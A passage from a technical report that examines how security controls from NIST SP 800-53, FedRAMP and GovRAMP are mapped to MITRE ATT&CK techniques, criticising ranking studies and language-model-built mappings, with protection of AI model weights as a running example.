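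CTID's new tool calculates this figure from a company's rules and scores how hard each rule is to evade and how well it separates attacks from normal activity. This is a big improvement on counting labels, and it would show the weakness of Sentinel's Empire query. But the tool analyzes the text of the rules using a catalog of known implementations, which CTID built partly with a language model. It doesn't run the attacks, so it can't establish that an alert will appear on a particular company's systems.

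MITRE runs attacks against security products in a separate program, ATT&CK Evaluations. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the results. These results are better evidence than a label in a mapping, because the product faced a real sequence of actions, but vendors often reduce them to a coverage percentage. Of the 19 vendors that Virkud and colleagues identified, 12 were advertising their performance in these evaluations, although MITRE declares no winners and advises buyers to examine the individual detections.

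Independent tests can also find failures that a rule count would not. Virkud and colleagues cite an experiment in which Karantzas and Patsakis tried four attack scenarios on 11 endpoint products, and every product missed at least one.

### What a buyer can infer, and what to test

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mappings Use Cases* warns that mapped coverage "does not mean complete protection". It also says an entry conveys "at least partial protection from, detection of, or response to" a technique. This overstates what an entry shows, since the rubric has a minimal score below partial.

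A buyer can use a product mapping to learn which features are relevant to a technique and whether they are supposed to prevent it or only detect it. The comments are often more useful than the scores, particularly when they describe a feature's limits. The mapping doesn't determine which controls a company needs, and it doesn't cover systems the company built itself.

A company can find out whether a feature works on its own systems by testing it. An AI developer that keeps its weights in S3 could store a dummy file of the same size with the same permissions, then try to copy it out. It should try several methods, such as using an employee's real credentials from a clean IP address, or copying the file in small pieces over a week. For each attempt, it would record whether an alert appeared, how long the alert took, and whether anyone acted on it. It would also need to count the false alarms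 in an ordinary week, because staff who get hundreds may ignore a real alert.

Timing could decide the outcome. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the attacker can copy them at 10 gigabits per second:

copying time = 8,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds

That is about 13 minutes. A feature with a partial detect score may check for attacks only every few hours, so the copy could be complete long before the alert.

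## Choosing controls from a mapping in a ranking study and a US government baseline

A company that can't implement hundreds of controls at once has to decide which to do first. One way is to count how many techniques each control addresses in a mapping. Rahman and Williams (2022) did this with CTID's mapping of SP 800-53 in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* and arrived at a list of 20 controls. FedRAMP, which vets cloud services for US federal agencies, instead scored each control against attacker techniques and used the scores to adjust its existing baseline.

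### How to rank controls by their links

Rahman and Williams combined CTID's mapping for ATT&CK 10 with ATT&CK's records of which adversaries use which techniques. Their data cover 298 controls, 188 techniques (excluding sub-techniques) and 669 adversaries (125 groups of attackers and 544 pieces of malware). Eikelenboom's higher count of 322 controls probably includes some that NIST has withdrawn.

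They define seven measures of a control's value. In the five below, T(c) is the set of techniques that the mapping links to control c:

- technique coverage = the number of techniques in T(c)
- redundancy = the average, over the techniques in T(c), of the number of other controls linked to the technique
- adversary coverage = the share of adversaries that use at least one technique in T(c)
- adversary technique coverage = the average, over all adversaries, of the share of their techniques that are in T(c)
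- mitigated risk = the sum, over the techniques in T(c), of likelihood × severity

The remaining two calculate technique coverage separately for each tactic and then average the results.

Likelihood is the share of adversaries that use the technique. Severity is an estimate of how much the technique helps an attacker achieve, based on what adversaries combine it with:

severity = k × e^(−h/8)

Here k is the number of tactics whose techniques adversaries have used alongside this one. The value h is the average, across those tactics, of the share of this technique's users who did not combine it with a technique from that tactic.

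Suppose a mapping links SI-4 (System Monitoring) to techniques A, B and C, and links AC-7 (the limit on failed logins) only to A. No control addresses D. Of four adversaries, one uses A and B, one A and C, one A and D, and one only D. B, C and D each serve a different tactic.

Three of the four adversaries use A, so its likelihood is 0.75. They combine it with three tactics, each in one of three cases, so h is 2/3 and the severity is 3 × e^(−0.083) = 2.76. The risk of A is therefore 0.75 × 2.76 = 2.07. The same calculation gives a risk of 0.25 each for B and C, and 0.47 for D.

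| Measure | SI-4 | AC-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique coverage | 3 | 1 |
| Redundancy | (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Adversary coverage | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Adversary technique coverage | (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 0)/4 = 62.5% | (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/4 = 37.5% |
| Mitigated risk | 2.07 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.57 | 2.07 |

Both controls get credit for the whole risk of A. Their mitigated risks add up to 4.64, although the total risk of all four techniques is only 3.04. The mapping does not distinguish a control that blocks an attack from one that slightly inconveniences the attacker, so both count the same.

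### The 20 controls

Only 101 of the 298 controls (34%) have a link to any technique, and 53 of the 188 techniques (28%) have no control. The links are also very unevenly spread. Half of the 101 controls address six techniques or fewer, while these ten address at least 68 each:

| Control | Techniques addressed | Average share of an adversary's techniques |
|---|---|---|
| SI-4, System Monitoring | 120 | 71% |
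| CM-6, Configuration Settings | 111 | 66% |
| CM-2, Baseline Configuration | 97 | 61% |
| AC-3, Access Enforcement | 91 | 47% |
| CM-7, Least Functionality | 85 | 51% |
| CA-7, Continuous Monitoring | 84 | 57% |
| AC-6, Least Privilege | 83 | 42% |
| SI-3, Malicious Code Protection | 81 | 62% |
| SI-7, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity | 70 | 41% |
| SC-7, Boundary Protection | 68 | 33% |

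To choose a cutoff, Rahman and Williams rescaled six of the measures to run from 0 to 1 and reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize correlated numbers. A clustering algorithm then split the 101 controls into a group of 20 with mostly high values and a group of 81 with mostly low ones.

The 20 "critical controls" are the ten in the table plus AC-2 (Account Management), AC-4 (Information Flow Enforcement), AC-5 (Separation of Duties), CA-8 (Penetration Testing), CM-5 (Access Restrictions for Change), CM-8 (System Component Inventory), IA-2 (Identification and Authentication), RA-5 (Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning), SI-2 (Flaw Remediation) and SI-10 (Information Input Validation). Together they address 134 of the 135 techniques that have any control. For 98% of adversaries, they address at least one of the techniques the adversary uses,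 and on average they address 72% of each adversary's techniques. Rahman and Williams urge organizations with no controls to start with these 20, and to put SI-4, SI-3, CM-6 and CM-2 first.

Rahman and Williams also call for new controls against the 53 techniques that have none. Many of these serve the Discovery tactic, in which an attacker explores a system after getting in. For example, 42% of adversaries use System Information Discovery (T1082) and 36% use File and Directory Discovery (T1083), which a thief might use to find model weights. But some of the 53 lack controls because of CTID's scope rules. Sixteen are preparations such as reconnaissance, which CTID left out, and Rahman and Williams accept that controls against those are mostly infeasible. Discovery is harder to judge. An organization can't simply block file listing, because ordinary users need it too, but reviewing logs could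 reveal someone listing files on an unusual scale. SP 800-53 already has controls for log review in its Audit and Accountability family, which CTID also left out.

### Why the list tells a company less than it seems to

SI-4 alone addresses at least one technique for 98% of adversaries and, on average, 71% of an adversary's techniques. Adding the other 19 controls raises the average to 72% and leaves the 98% unchanged. The highest possible average is about 73%, because an average of 27% of an adversary's techniques have no control at all. Taken literally, these numbers imply that a company with system monitoring would gain almost nothing from limiting access to its data or patching its software. Rahman and Williams don't draw that conclusion, but the 72% is not evidence for the other 19 controls on their list.

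The figures are even more lopsided for data theft, where SI-4, the monitoring control, is linked to all nine exfiltration techniques in ATT&CK 10. The count doesn't measure whether anyone would react before the data had been copied out.

The clustering doesn't change much either. The 20 critical controls are exactly the 20 with the highest technique coverage, so picking the 20 controls with the most links would have produced the same list. Rahman and Williams found that the top eight controls are the same by nearly every measure, and they attribute this to the other measures being calculated from the same links. They conclude that technique coverage is the most important measure. Because the measures share the same links, their agreement also doesn't make the ranking more credible.

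Mitigated risk mostly measures how popular a technique is with adversaries. Since h can't be greater than 1, the exponential part of the severity formula always lies between 0.88 and 1, so how often adversaries make a given combination hardly affects the severity. The published risks are also very close to the share of adversaries that use each technique. System Information Discovery, which 42% of adversaries use, has a risk of 0.40, and File and Directory Discovery, which 36% use, has a risk of 0.34. The measure doesn't reflect what the victim would lose, so an AI developer for which one theft of its weights would be catastrophic needs a different severity score. Rahman and Williams suggest that organizations recalculate risk with their own data and assets.

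A control counts as covering an adversary if it is linked to even one technique that the adversary uses. SC-10, which ends network connections after a session or a period of inactivity, is linked to only one technique, but 43% of adversaries use that technique, so SC-10 covers 43% of adversaries. MP-7, which restricts removable media such as USB drives, is linked to five techniques but covers only 6% of adversaries. A company worried about an employee walking out with a copy of the weights would be wrong to treat SC-10 as the more valuable control.

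The choice of adversaries also affects the results. Malware makes up 81% of the adversaries, and each piece counts as much as a group that has run campaigns for years. This may explain why SI-3, which covers antivirus software, ranks eighth by technique coverage but third by mitigated risk.

Rahman and Williams acknowledge that the mapping can't show whether a control works fully or partially, or whether it needs other controls to work. They also say they did not investigate why SI-4 ranks so high. Their advice that organizations "must" implement the top four controls first is too strong given those caveats.

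The list itself is still sensible. It overlaps with 13 of the 20 items on an older CIS list of priorities, and few security engineers would object to patching, access control or secure settings. But all 20 of Rahman and Williams's controls are already in NIST's high baseline, so an AI developer that starts from that baseline, as it probably should, would find no new controls in the list. At most, it could use the ranking to decide which controls to implement first.

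Rahman and Williams published their data and code so that others could rerun the analysis when ATT&CK or the mapping changes. SI-4 would probably rank at or near the top again in a rerun on CTID's newest table, as it did in Eikelenboom's later count for ransomware groups.

### Adding cost makes the weak links matter more

The ranking takes no account of money, staff or time. AC-7 is a setting that an administrator can change in minutes, while CM-8 requires a full inventory of the company's systems. A company with a limited budget would want the cheapest set of controls that does the job, and the usual way to find one is to write the choice as an optimization problem:

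minimize the sum of cost(c) × x(c)

subject to: for every technique, the sum of x(c) over the controls linked to it is at least 1

Here x(c) is 1 if the company implements control c and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example, leaving aside D, the solution is to implement SI-4 and drop AC-7, because A already has a control. The company would then have monitoring that might alert someone to password guessing, but not the lockout that slows it down. A ranking would have kept AC-7, though further down the list. The optimizer removes it because the second line of the problem treats any single linked control as sufficient, an assumption that isn't part of CTID's mapping.

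Rahman and Williams describe several earlier methods that avoid this by using more information. Dutta and Al-Shaer linked the CIS Controls to the phases of an attack and selected the most cost-effective ones using the probability of each phase, the weaknesses of the company's assets, and risk. Sawik used integer programming, the general form of the problem above, to balance cost against risk. Hadar and colleagues simulated attacks through a particular network to find missing controls, which can reveal a complete attack path left open despite a high coverage percentage.

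Rahman and Williams suggest feeding their measures into such methods. This would bring cost into the choice, but it would also carry over the assumption that every link is equally good. An optimizer favors low-cost controls that score well, so it will tend to select the controls with the most overstated links. It most needs an estimate of how much each control does against each technique. *Threat Modeling for Optimal Enterprise Protections Against Known Cybersecurity Threats* proposes searching for the most efficient set of defenses with graded scores, using the method that FedRAMP also borrowed.

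### How .govCAR scores a defense

The method began at the US Defense Department in 2015. The Department of Homeland Security adapted it for civilian agencies as .govCAR (.gov Cybersecurity Architecture Review). CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, used it to advise those agencies on where to invest. CISA (2020) presents it as a shift from compliance toward a threat-based approach.

Bokan and Santos, in *Managing Cybersecurity Risk Using Threat Based Methodology for Evaluation of Cybersecurity Architectures*, describe how it works:

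1. Analysts take a list of the things attackers have been seen to do. .govCAR used one from the National Security Agency (NSA), with 186 "threat actions" that are similar to ATT&CK techniques.
2. They describe the defenses on a typical network, where each one sits, and which traffic passes through it. They use general types, such as "firewall", and not particular products.
3. They score each defense against each threat action, separately for protecting, detecting and responding. A score can be none, limited, moderate or significant.
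4. They put the scores into a grid called a coverage map, which shows gaps and overlaps.

Protecting requires a defense to limit or contain the threat action in time to matter. Detecting requires a sensor and some analysis of what it collects. Responding includes supplying data that help after the attack. A defense can do one of these well and another badly. In Bokan and Santos's example, a firewall that drops all traffic on a certain port protects against attacks through that port but may not record the attempts. An intrusion detection system can issue an alert about the same traffic without stopping it.

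These scores provide the information that the CTID links counted by Rahman and Williams lack. For example, SI-4 could score well for detection and poorly for protection. A company that cares mainly about keeping its weights secret could then ignore the detection column.

The analysts combine several defenses by keeping the highest score in each cell. Bokan and Santos do this for three kinds of phone security software: one manages devices, one looks for threats on them, and one vets apps before installation. With device management alone, many cells score "limited", and adding the other two raises most of these to "significant". None of the three covers anything in the first three stages of an attack. The highest-score rule is conservative, because two limited defenses that stop an attack only in combination still count as limited. The scores also don't reflect redundancy, since adding a second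 significant defense leaves them unchanged.

A second grid, the heat map, shows which threat actions deserve attention first, based on their prevalence (how often analysts have seen them) and maneuverability (how many other actions would achieve the same objective). CIS's attack patterns don't include maneuverability, which is useful because blocking one action achieves little if an attacker has 20 ways to reach the same objective.

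The scores are still judgments. The procedure doesn't require anyone to run an attack, and the result for "firewall" depends on how the analysts assume it is configured. So .govCAR is more informative than a list of links but no better tested.

### FedRAMP's attempt

FedRAMP lets a cloud company complete one security assessment and then sell to many agencies. Its baselines start from NIST's low, moderate and high baselines and add controls. Every company in the program must spend time and money on each added control, so FedRAMP needed a way to justify the additions.

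In February 2021, FedRAMP published a white paper on scoring controls by threat. Federal News Network's *A threat-based methodology is FedRAMP’s next step toward simplicity with rigor* quotes FedRAMP as saying that the .govCAR team had developed a way to score each SP 800-53 Revision 4 control against the NSA's list. Brian Conrad, then FedRAMP's acting director, said the aim was to make sure the baseline controls help protect, detect and respond. "We're not adding controls, just because we think it's a good idea," he said.

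FedRAMP then moved to Revision 5 and replaced the NSA's list with ATT&CK 8.2, the version CIS also used. Executive Gov reported in February 2022 that FedRAMP analyzed every control in its high baseline. That baseline later came to 410 items, more than the 298 controls in the whole catalog, so the count must include enhancements. Including them is an advantage over CTID's mapping, which leaves them out. But because FedRAMP scored only what is in the high baseline, its analysis can't be used to identify valuable controls outside it.

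Scoring CM-6 was also harder than scoring a firewall. Most people would agree on roughly what a firewall does, but the effect of CM-6 on a technique depends almost entirely on which settings the organization chooses. An expert has to imagine a typical company's choices, and a different expert could reasonably imagine better or worse ones.

FedRAMP intended to use the scoring approach in eight other parts of the authorization process, according to *FedRAMP Plans to Apply CISA’s .govCAR Method to Other Authorization Aspects* (Edwards, 2021). Conrad had mentioned lighter annual assessments and risk profiles, which would give officials numbers to use when deciding whether to approve a system.

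### What the scores changed

The threat scores had their clearest effect on the draft baselines of December 2021. Using them, FedRAMP proposed adding one control to the low baseline and 17 to the moderate one, according to Executive Gov. The audit firm A-LIGN reported 22 additions to the high baseline in *Understanding the New FedRAMP Rev 5 Baselines*, and credits the method with keeping the additions few. So the scores served mainly to limit the controls that FedRAMP itself added, which makes sense for a program that companies had long criticized as burdensome.

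The final baselines, approved in May 2023, look different. FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023) gives these totals:

| Baseline | Controls and enhancements |
|---|---|
| Low | 156 |
| Moderate | 323 |
| High | 410 |

The low baseline consists of NIST's 149 items plus seven from FedRAMP. If the draft's single addition was also counted from NIST's baseline, which seems likely, FedRAMP restored six items that it had left out of the draft. It kept every item that NIST required, however low the item's threat score. Everything it added was already in its own Revision 4 baselines or NIST's new ones. The biggest change, a set of controls on supply chain risk, came from NIST.

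The threat scores can therefore have influenced only which of FedRAMP's older extras survived. They may have had some effect, since FedRAMP's moderate and high baselines shrank slightly even though NIST's grew. But the overview gives another reason for the reduction. NIST had adopted many of the extras itself, and FedRAMP wanted to align more closely with NIST. FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Baselines Have Been Approved and Released!* (2023) also cites alignment with NIST and more guidance, and doesn't credit the threat scores with any change. FedRAMP ended up making a few adjustments to NIST's baselines rather than deriving its own from attacker techniques.

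### What became of the method by 2026

FedRAMP is phasing out the Revision 5 process. It will stop accepting new applications on June 11, 2027, and existing certifications will probably end by 2029, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026). The replacement, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated evidence. FedRAMP promises to update its rules every year to account for new threats, but threat scores have no role in the change described in the June notice.

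The same notice removes most of the values that FedRAMP had filled in for its controls, such as how often a company must perform a task. FedRAMP argues that companies had come to treat these minimums as the most they needed to do. If a task was required every 30 days, companies aimed for 30 days, even when their commercial service did it daily. Companies will now set and document their own values, which FedRAMP and the agencies will review.

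This could well improve security, but it makes any fixed score for a control less meaningful. A limit of three failed logins deserves a higher protection score against password guessing than a limit of 1,000. When FedRAMP prescribed the limit, a scorer could at least assume that every company used it.

Threat scores for controls have survived at the state and local level. GovRAMP, a nonprofit formerly called StateRAMP, vets cloud services for state and local governments. Its entry-level assessment checks 40 controls and enhancements that it selected for their high "control protection values". GovRAMP's *Single Security Snapshot* attributes these values to a study of SP 800-53 and ATT&CK, which may well be FedRAMP's. The company's result is a percentage:

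score = 100 × (sum of the values of the controls in place) ÷ (sum of the values of all 40)

A further status called Core requires 60 controls, which GovRAMP also selected and prioritized with ATT&CK. Companies in the ongoing version of the entry-level program get a new score every quarter and must show improvement. The program is a reasonable start for a small company, and the weights give the company a reason to begin with the controls GovRAMP thinks matter most.

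The weights may still favor broad controls, though. AWS says SI-3 and CM-6 have a higher weight because of their "broader impact", and both are near the top of Rahman and Williams's ranking. Adding up graded scores across techniques can also favor broad controls. Suppose "limited" is worth one point and "significant" three. A control with a limited effect on 60 techniques gets 60 points, while one with a significant effect on ten gets 30. If those ten include every practical way of copying model weights out, an AI developer should prefer the control with 30 points.

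### A starting list against an adjusted baseline

The two approaches differ in what they ask of the mapping:

| | Rahman and Williams | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| What they rate | Whole controls | Controls and enhancements |
| How they rate it | Number of links to techniques, partly weighted by use | Scores for protecting, detecting and responding |
| Where they start | No controls in place | NIST's baselines |
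| What they produce | 20 controls to implement first | A few changes to a long list |
| If a rating is wrong | A useful control may miss the list | An extra control may stay or go |

FedRAMP uses the mapping much more safely than Rahman and Williams, who let it determine their whole list of controls and so miss any family that CTID left out. In FedRAMP's baseline, a control that scores badly by mistake stays as long as NIST requires it, so errors affect only a few borderline controls. Good scores also have little effect.

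GovRAMP's 40 controls show what difference the scores can make when they do determine the list. AWS names 22 of them as examples, and 13 of these are among Rahman and Williams's 20. The other nine are:

- AC-17 (Remote Access), IA-5 (Authenticator Management) and SC-28 (Protection of Information at Rest), which CTID maps to fewer techniques than the top 20
- CM-4 (Impact Analyses) and CM-9 (Configuration Management Plan), which have no links in the data that Rahman and Williams used
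- AU-7 and AU-11, which cover analyzing and keeping logs, IR-4 (Incident Handling) and MA-3 (Maintenance Tools), which belong to families that CTID left out

Several of these would be important for protecting model weights. SC-28 covers encryption of stored data, and without AU-11 a company might not have the logs it needs to find out what a thief took. Scoring detection and response openly allows a ranking to include controls like AU-11, which CTID's scope rules exclude.

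Neither selection includes physical protection. The nine families AWS lists for GovRAMP leave it out, and so does CTID's mapping. FedRAMP's baselines include it because they inherit it from NIST, and FedRAMP did not use the threat scores to remove anything NIST required.

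## How far separately made mappings agree, including those made by language models

A mapping depends on people's judgment, so one test is whether other people would produce the same one. Two analysts can map the same techniques without seeing each other's answers, or one team can use two methods and compare the results. Agreement does not show that a control works, since two analysts can share a mistaken belief. Checking whether a control works takes an attack test of the kind Bodeau and colleagues proposed.

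Published mappings rarely report whether they were tested or independently repeated. None of the mappings in the earlier sections includes attack test results, and CTID's four steps don't include having a second analyst repeat the work. Where separately made lists can be compared, they agree poorly. MITRE's two lists for credential dumping share 19% of their controls, and three endpoint products agreed on 12.5% of their technique labels.

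Review by colleagues is easier to arrange, but it is a weaker test. In *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK's Mitigations*, Ruohonen, Kang and Ramadan (2025) matched ATT&CK's mitigations to the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. One author made the mapping, the other two reviewed it, and they recorded only four disagreements. But a reviewer who sees an answer first will probably accept it if it is defensible, even if they would have chosen a different one. Ruohonen and colleagues also note that there are few empirical evaluations of ATT&CK's mitigations.

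Even with independent analysts, the raw percentage of agreement can mislead. Most controls do nothing against most techniques, so two analysts who reject nearly every pair will agree most of the time whatever they think of the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts each accept 20% of pairs. They would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and can handle more than two raters.

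### One mapping made in four ways

The most informative figures come from *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025), which examines three attacks on the software supply chain, where the attacker reaches victims through software they depend on. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders tampered with a vendor's build process. In the Log4j attacks, attackers exploited a flaw in a widely used logging library. In the XZ Utils attack, someone became a maintainer of an open-source compression tool and added a backdoor.

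The team wanted to know which defenses would have helped. For their list of defenses they used P-SSCRM, a framework that merges ten others, including NIST's guidance on secure software development, into 73 tasks. One task is multi-factor authentication, so the tasks can be about as specific as an SP 800-53 enhancement. ATT&CK 16.1 has 203 techniques, which makes 14,819 possible pairs of technique and task. Nobody had mapped them before, and the team used four strategies to find candidates:

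| Strategy | How it works | Pairs found | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining | Follows existing mappings from ATT&CK through other catalogs, such as SP 800-53, to P-SSCRM | 2,534 | 17% |
| Language model | Asks GPT-4o-mini, one pair at a time, whether the task mitigates the technique | 2,259 | 15% |
| ATT&CK's mitigations | Matches each mitigation to tasks, then takes the techniques that ATT&CK attaches to it | 548 | 4% |
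| Incident reports | Collects responses and recommendations from 106 reports on the three attacks | 296 | 2% |

The team found 183 mappings between frameworks, but chaining them produced only 17 complete paths from ATT&CK to P-SSCRM that had data.

Hamer and colleagues kept the 235 of 4,366 unique pairs that at least three of the four strategies had found. Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025) published the mapping in *Your ATs to Ts* with slightly higher totals, 251 of 4,458. The 16 additional pairs are for three tasks that the team found missing from all ten frameworks. Chaining couldn't map those tasks, so the team accepted pairs that two strategies had found.

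Krippendorff's alpha between the strategies was 0.1, barely better than chance. The published totals imply that at least three quarters of the candidate pairs came from a single strategy. Hamer and colleagues treat the low alpha as a reason to combine strategies, since none can substitute for another. That is sensible, but such low agreement also means that a team with only one strategy would have published a very different mapping. Chaining alone would have produced ten times as many entries as Hamer and colleagues kept.

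Some of the agreement may be an artifact of shared sources. The team calls its strategies independent, but one of the chains goes through SP 800-53, probably using CTID's table, which CTID builds from ATT&CK's mitigations. The third strategy starts from the same mitigations. Two of the three votes that a pair needs could therefore come from one decision by ATT&CK's editors.

### What the majority rule keeps and drops

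The rule removed some bad entries. For example, GPT-4o-mini listed producing an attestation (a formal statement that a developer followed certain practices) as a mitigation for Masquerading (T1036), in which attackers disguise malicious files as legitimate ones. No other strategy supported this pair, so it isn't in the final table.

But the rule also removed good mappings. Chaining had linked automated security scanning to Unsecured Credentials (T1552), a sensible link because scanners can find passwords left in source code, but the final table omits it. For Brute Force (T1110), the table lists only role-based access control, although multi-factor authentication is among the 73 tasks and ATT&CK recommends it against this technique. The incident reports may have contained little about password guessing, in which case all three other strategies had to agree. A missing entry in this table is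 therefore weak evidence that a task doesn't help.

Requiring several methods to agree favors general tasks, because every method is likely to propose them. Hamer and colleagues ranked tasks by multiplying the number of attacks each one helps against by the number of techniques it helps against. Role-based access control came first with 90, followed by system monitoring with 87 and boundary protection with 75. In the current table, system monitoring appears on 63 of 136 techniques. SI-4, the equivalent SP 800-53 control, has the same advantage in CTID's table, so requiring agreement doesn't remove the bias toward broad controls.

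In August 2026 the team extended the table to more of the techniques used in the three attacks. Two researchers independently judged the candidates by comparing ATT&CK's descriptions with the tasks' objectives and assessment questions. Their agreement was very high (kappa = 0.85). A third author helped settle the 26 disagreements, and the team added 79 entries.

This result shows that two people can apply the same instructions consistently. It is weaker evidence that the whole mapping is reliable, because they judged only a shortlist of pairs that the incident reports and at least one other strategy had already suggested. Picking the same pairs from all 14,819 would be a much harder test. The size of the shortlist is also unclear. Hamer and colleagues give it as 437 pairs, but the incident reports produced only 296 pairs in total, so 437 is more likely the number before filtering.

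Analysts who map consistently can still disagree with a team that uses different rules. The two researchers linked system monitoring to System Information Discovery (T1082) and File and Directory Discovery (T1083), but neither technique was mapped to any control in the CTID data that Rahman and Williams analyzed.

### How missed techniques become missed controls

A company that chooses controls by technique first needs a list of techniques, often taken from incident reports. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 automated methods of extracting techniques from 90 reports on three attacks. It then used the P-SSCRM mapping to find which tasks (called "controls" in the paper) a company would miss.

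They describe the original mapping as having 4,453 candidate pairs over 198 techniques, 97 of them confirmed by agreement among several strategies. Hamer's team gives 94 confirmed techniques, because the other three have an entry only for one of the newly added tasks. The gap between 4,453 and 4,458 candidates has no obvious explanation.

The methods fall into three types. Some use rules about words and grammar, some are classifiers trained to label sentences, and some ask a language model. The table gives the share of needed controls that one of the strongest methods of each type found:

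| Method | SolarWinds (35 controls) | XZ Utils (32) | Log4j (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, full version | 46% | 34% | 13% |
| Classifier (BERT, cased) | 37% | 25% | 47% |
| Language model, shown the five most relevant ATT&CK entries | 77% | 75% | 71% |

Haque and colleagues conclude that missing about 10% of the techniques leads to missing about 23% of the controls. A control that helps against several techniques stays on the list as long as the method finds one of them, so the controls lost are mostly those with only one technique. For example, Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) has 21 tasks in the current table, and seven of them, including the use of software bills of materials, appear under no other technique. If a method found every technique in the SolarWinds reports except T1195, it would lose those seven, or 20% of the 35 controls.

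The mechanism is real, but the usual size of its effect is doubtful. The 77% figure is for SolarWinds, where the language models' technique recall (the share of real techniques they found) leveled off at about 75%. The results for controls were therefore no worse than those for techniques in that attack. The paper compares the 77% with 90% technique coverage, which must come from somewhere else or from a different calculation.

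The paper also reports that all 29 methods missed system monitoring in all three attacks. This is very hard to reconcile with the published mapping, because a method would have to miss dozens of techniques to miss this task. A method can also include the task by reporting a technique that wasn't used. All 15 classifiers wrongly reported Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) for at least one attack, and system monitoring is one of that technique's tasks.

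The percentages also don't penalize unnecessary controls, although the paper's definition of coverage would. The 77% is 27 of the 35 needed controls, so a method that reported every technique in ATT&CK would score 100% and give the company a list too long to be useful.

The only language model in the study was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and current models should extract techniques much better. Controls that depend on a single technique would still be a problem. More reports help, though most methods stopped improving noticeably after five to 15. The gap could be larger for a company with only one or two reports on the attackers it worries about.

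### Comparing the text of controls and mitigations

Software can also make the mapping itself. *Enhancing RMF and ATT&CK Mapping Accuracy through Sentence-BERT and Mitigation Parameters Integration* (2026) describes a system for the South Korean military's version of NIST's risk management process. It uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

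similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Comparing a control directly with a technique works badly because their wording has little in common. ATT&CK's mitigations read more like controls, so the researchers go through them:

1. Compare the control with each of ATT&CK's 44 mitigations.
2. Keep the mitigations whose similarity exceeds 0.45.
3. Collect every technique that ATT&CK attaches to them.
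4. Score each technique by its most similar mitigation, and return the top five.

This is close to what CTID's analysts do, except that a calculation replaces their reading. Its weakness is in the last step, where all the techniques under the best mitigation get the same score. A broad mitigation may have a hundred techniques, so the choice of five is close to arbitrary. A combined design breaks these ties by adding the direct similarity between control and technique.

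The researchers ran four designs on all 1,189 controls and enhancements in SP 800-53 and compared the output with CTID's table:

| Design | Items that got any techniques | Items with at least one match in the top five | Share of CTID's entries found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 1,189 | 428 (36%) | 1.7% |
| Direct comparison, reordered by a second model | 1,189 | 451 (38%) | 1.8% |
| Through mitigations | 419 | 247 (59%) | 1.0% |
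| Combined | 1,189 | 880 (74%) | 2.1% |

The paper's main result is a recall of 0.74 for the combined design, "restricted" to controls for which the system made a prediction. The restriction changes nothing, because the combined design made predictions for every item. By the paper's own definition, recall should be 0.021, and 0.74 is the share of items with at least one match.

The 2.1% figure understates the system's performance. It returns only five techniques per control, while CTID lists 47 on average, so even a perfect tool could find only about a tenth of CTID's entries. The answer key also uses ATT&CK 10.1, while the technique data uses 14.1, so any technique added in between that the system returns counts as an error.

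The 880 matches are also hard to explain. CTID maps about 100 controls and no enhancements, so most of the 1,189 items have no CTID mapping to match. The researchers may have applied each base control's mappings to its enhancements, but even that might not be enough to produce 880 matches.

### Looking up CTID's table and calling it accuracy

Radaideh and Khreis (2026), in *SMSI*, a course project at the University of Ottawa, built a longer pipeline. It starts with a model of a computer system, finds known vulnerabilities in the system's software, predicts which ATT&CK techniques would exploit them, and recommends SP 800-53 controls. For the last stage it looks up the technique in CTID's table and adds a measure of text similarity:

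score = 0.72 × (1 if the pair is in CTID's table, otherwise 0) + 0.28 × similarity

Controls in CTID's table score at least 0.72 and all others score at most 0.28, so CTID's controls always rank first. Similarity only determines the order of CTID's controls, unless a technique has no entries in the table, in which case it determines which controls are recommended.

Radaideh and Khreis report a precision of 1.0 for the lookup, meaning that every control it returns is correct. They checked the controls against the same table the lookup took them from, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed.

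Their test of text similarity was more demanding. They set aside 94 techniques and had several models rank the controls for each without using the table. The best model, SecureBERT, ranked one of CTID's controls first for 45% of the techniques and at least one in the top ten for 80%. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.582. This measure scores each technique 1 if the highest-ranked correct control is first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the scores.

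A useless program that always put SI-4 first, whatever the attack, would probably beat the 45% score. In the data that Rahman and Williams used, SI-4 has an entry for 120 of the 135 techniques with any control, so the program's answer would be counted as correct for 89% of them. The exact figure would differ for Radaideh and Khreis's data, which include sub-techniques, but SI-4 is just as common in CTID's newer table.

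The recommendations also depend on the earlier stages. On 419 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, the best language model, Gemma-4 26B, ranked a correct technique first only 52% of the time. When the technique is wrong, the lookup still returns a plausible list of controls, each traceable to a CTID entry. Radaideh and Khreis advise that human analysts review the results. This is necessary, but a reviewer who checks only the last stage would miss a wrong technique.

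### Why agreement with the answer key proves little

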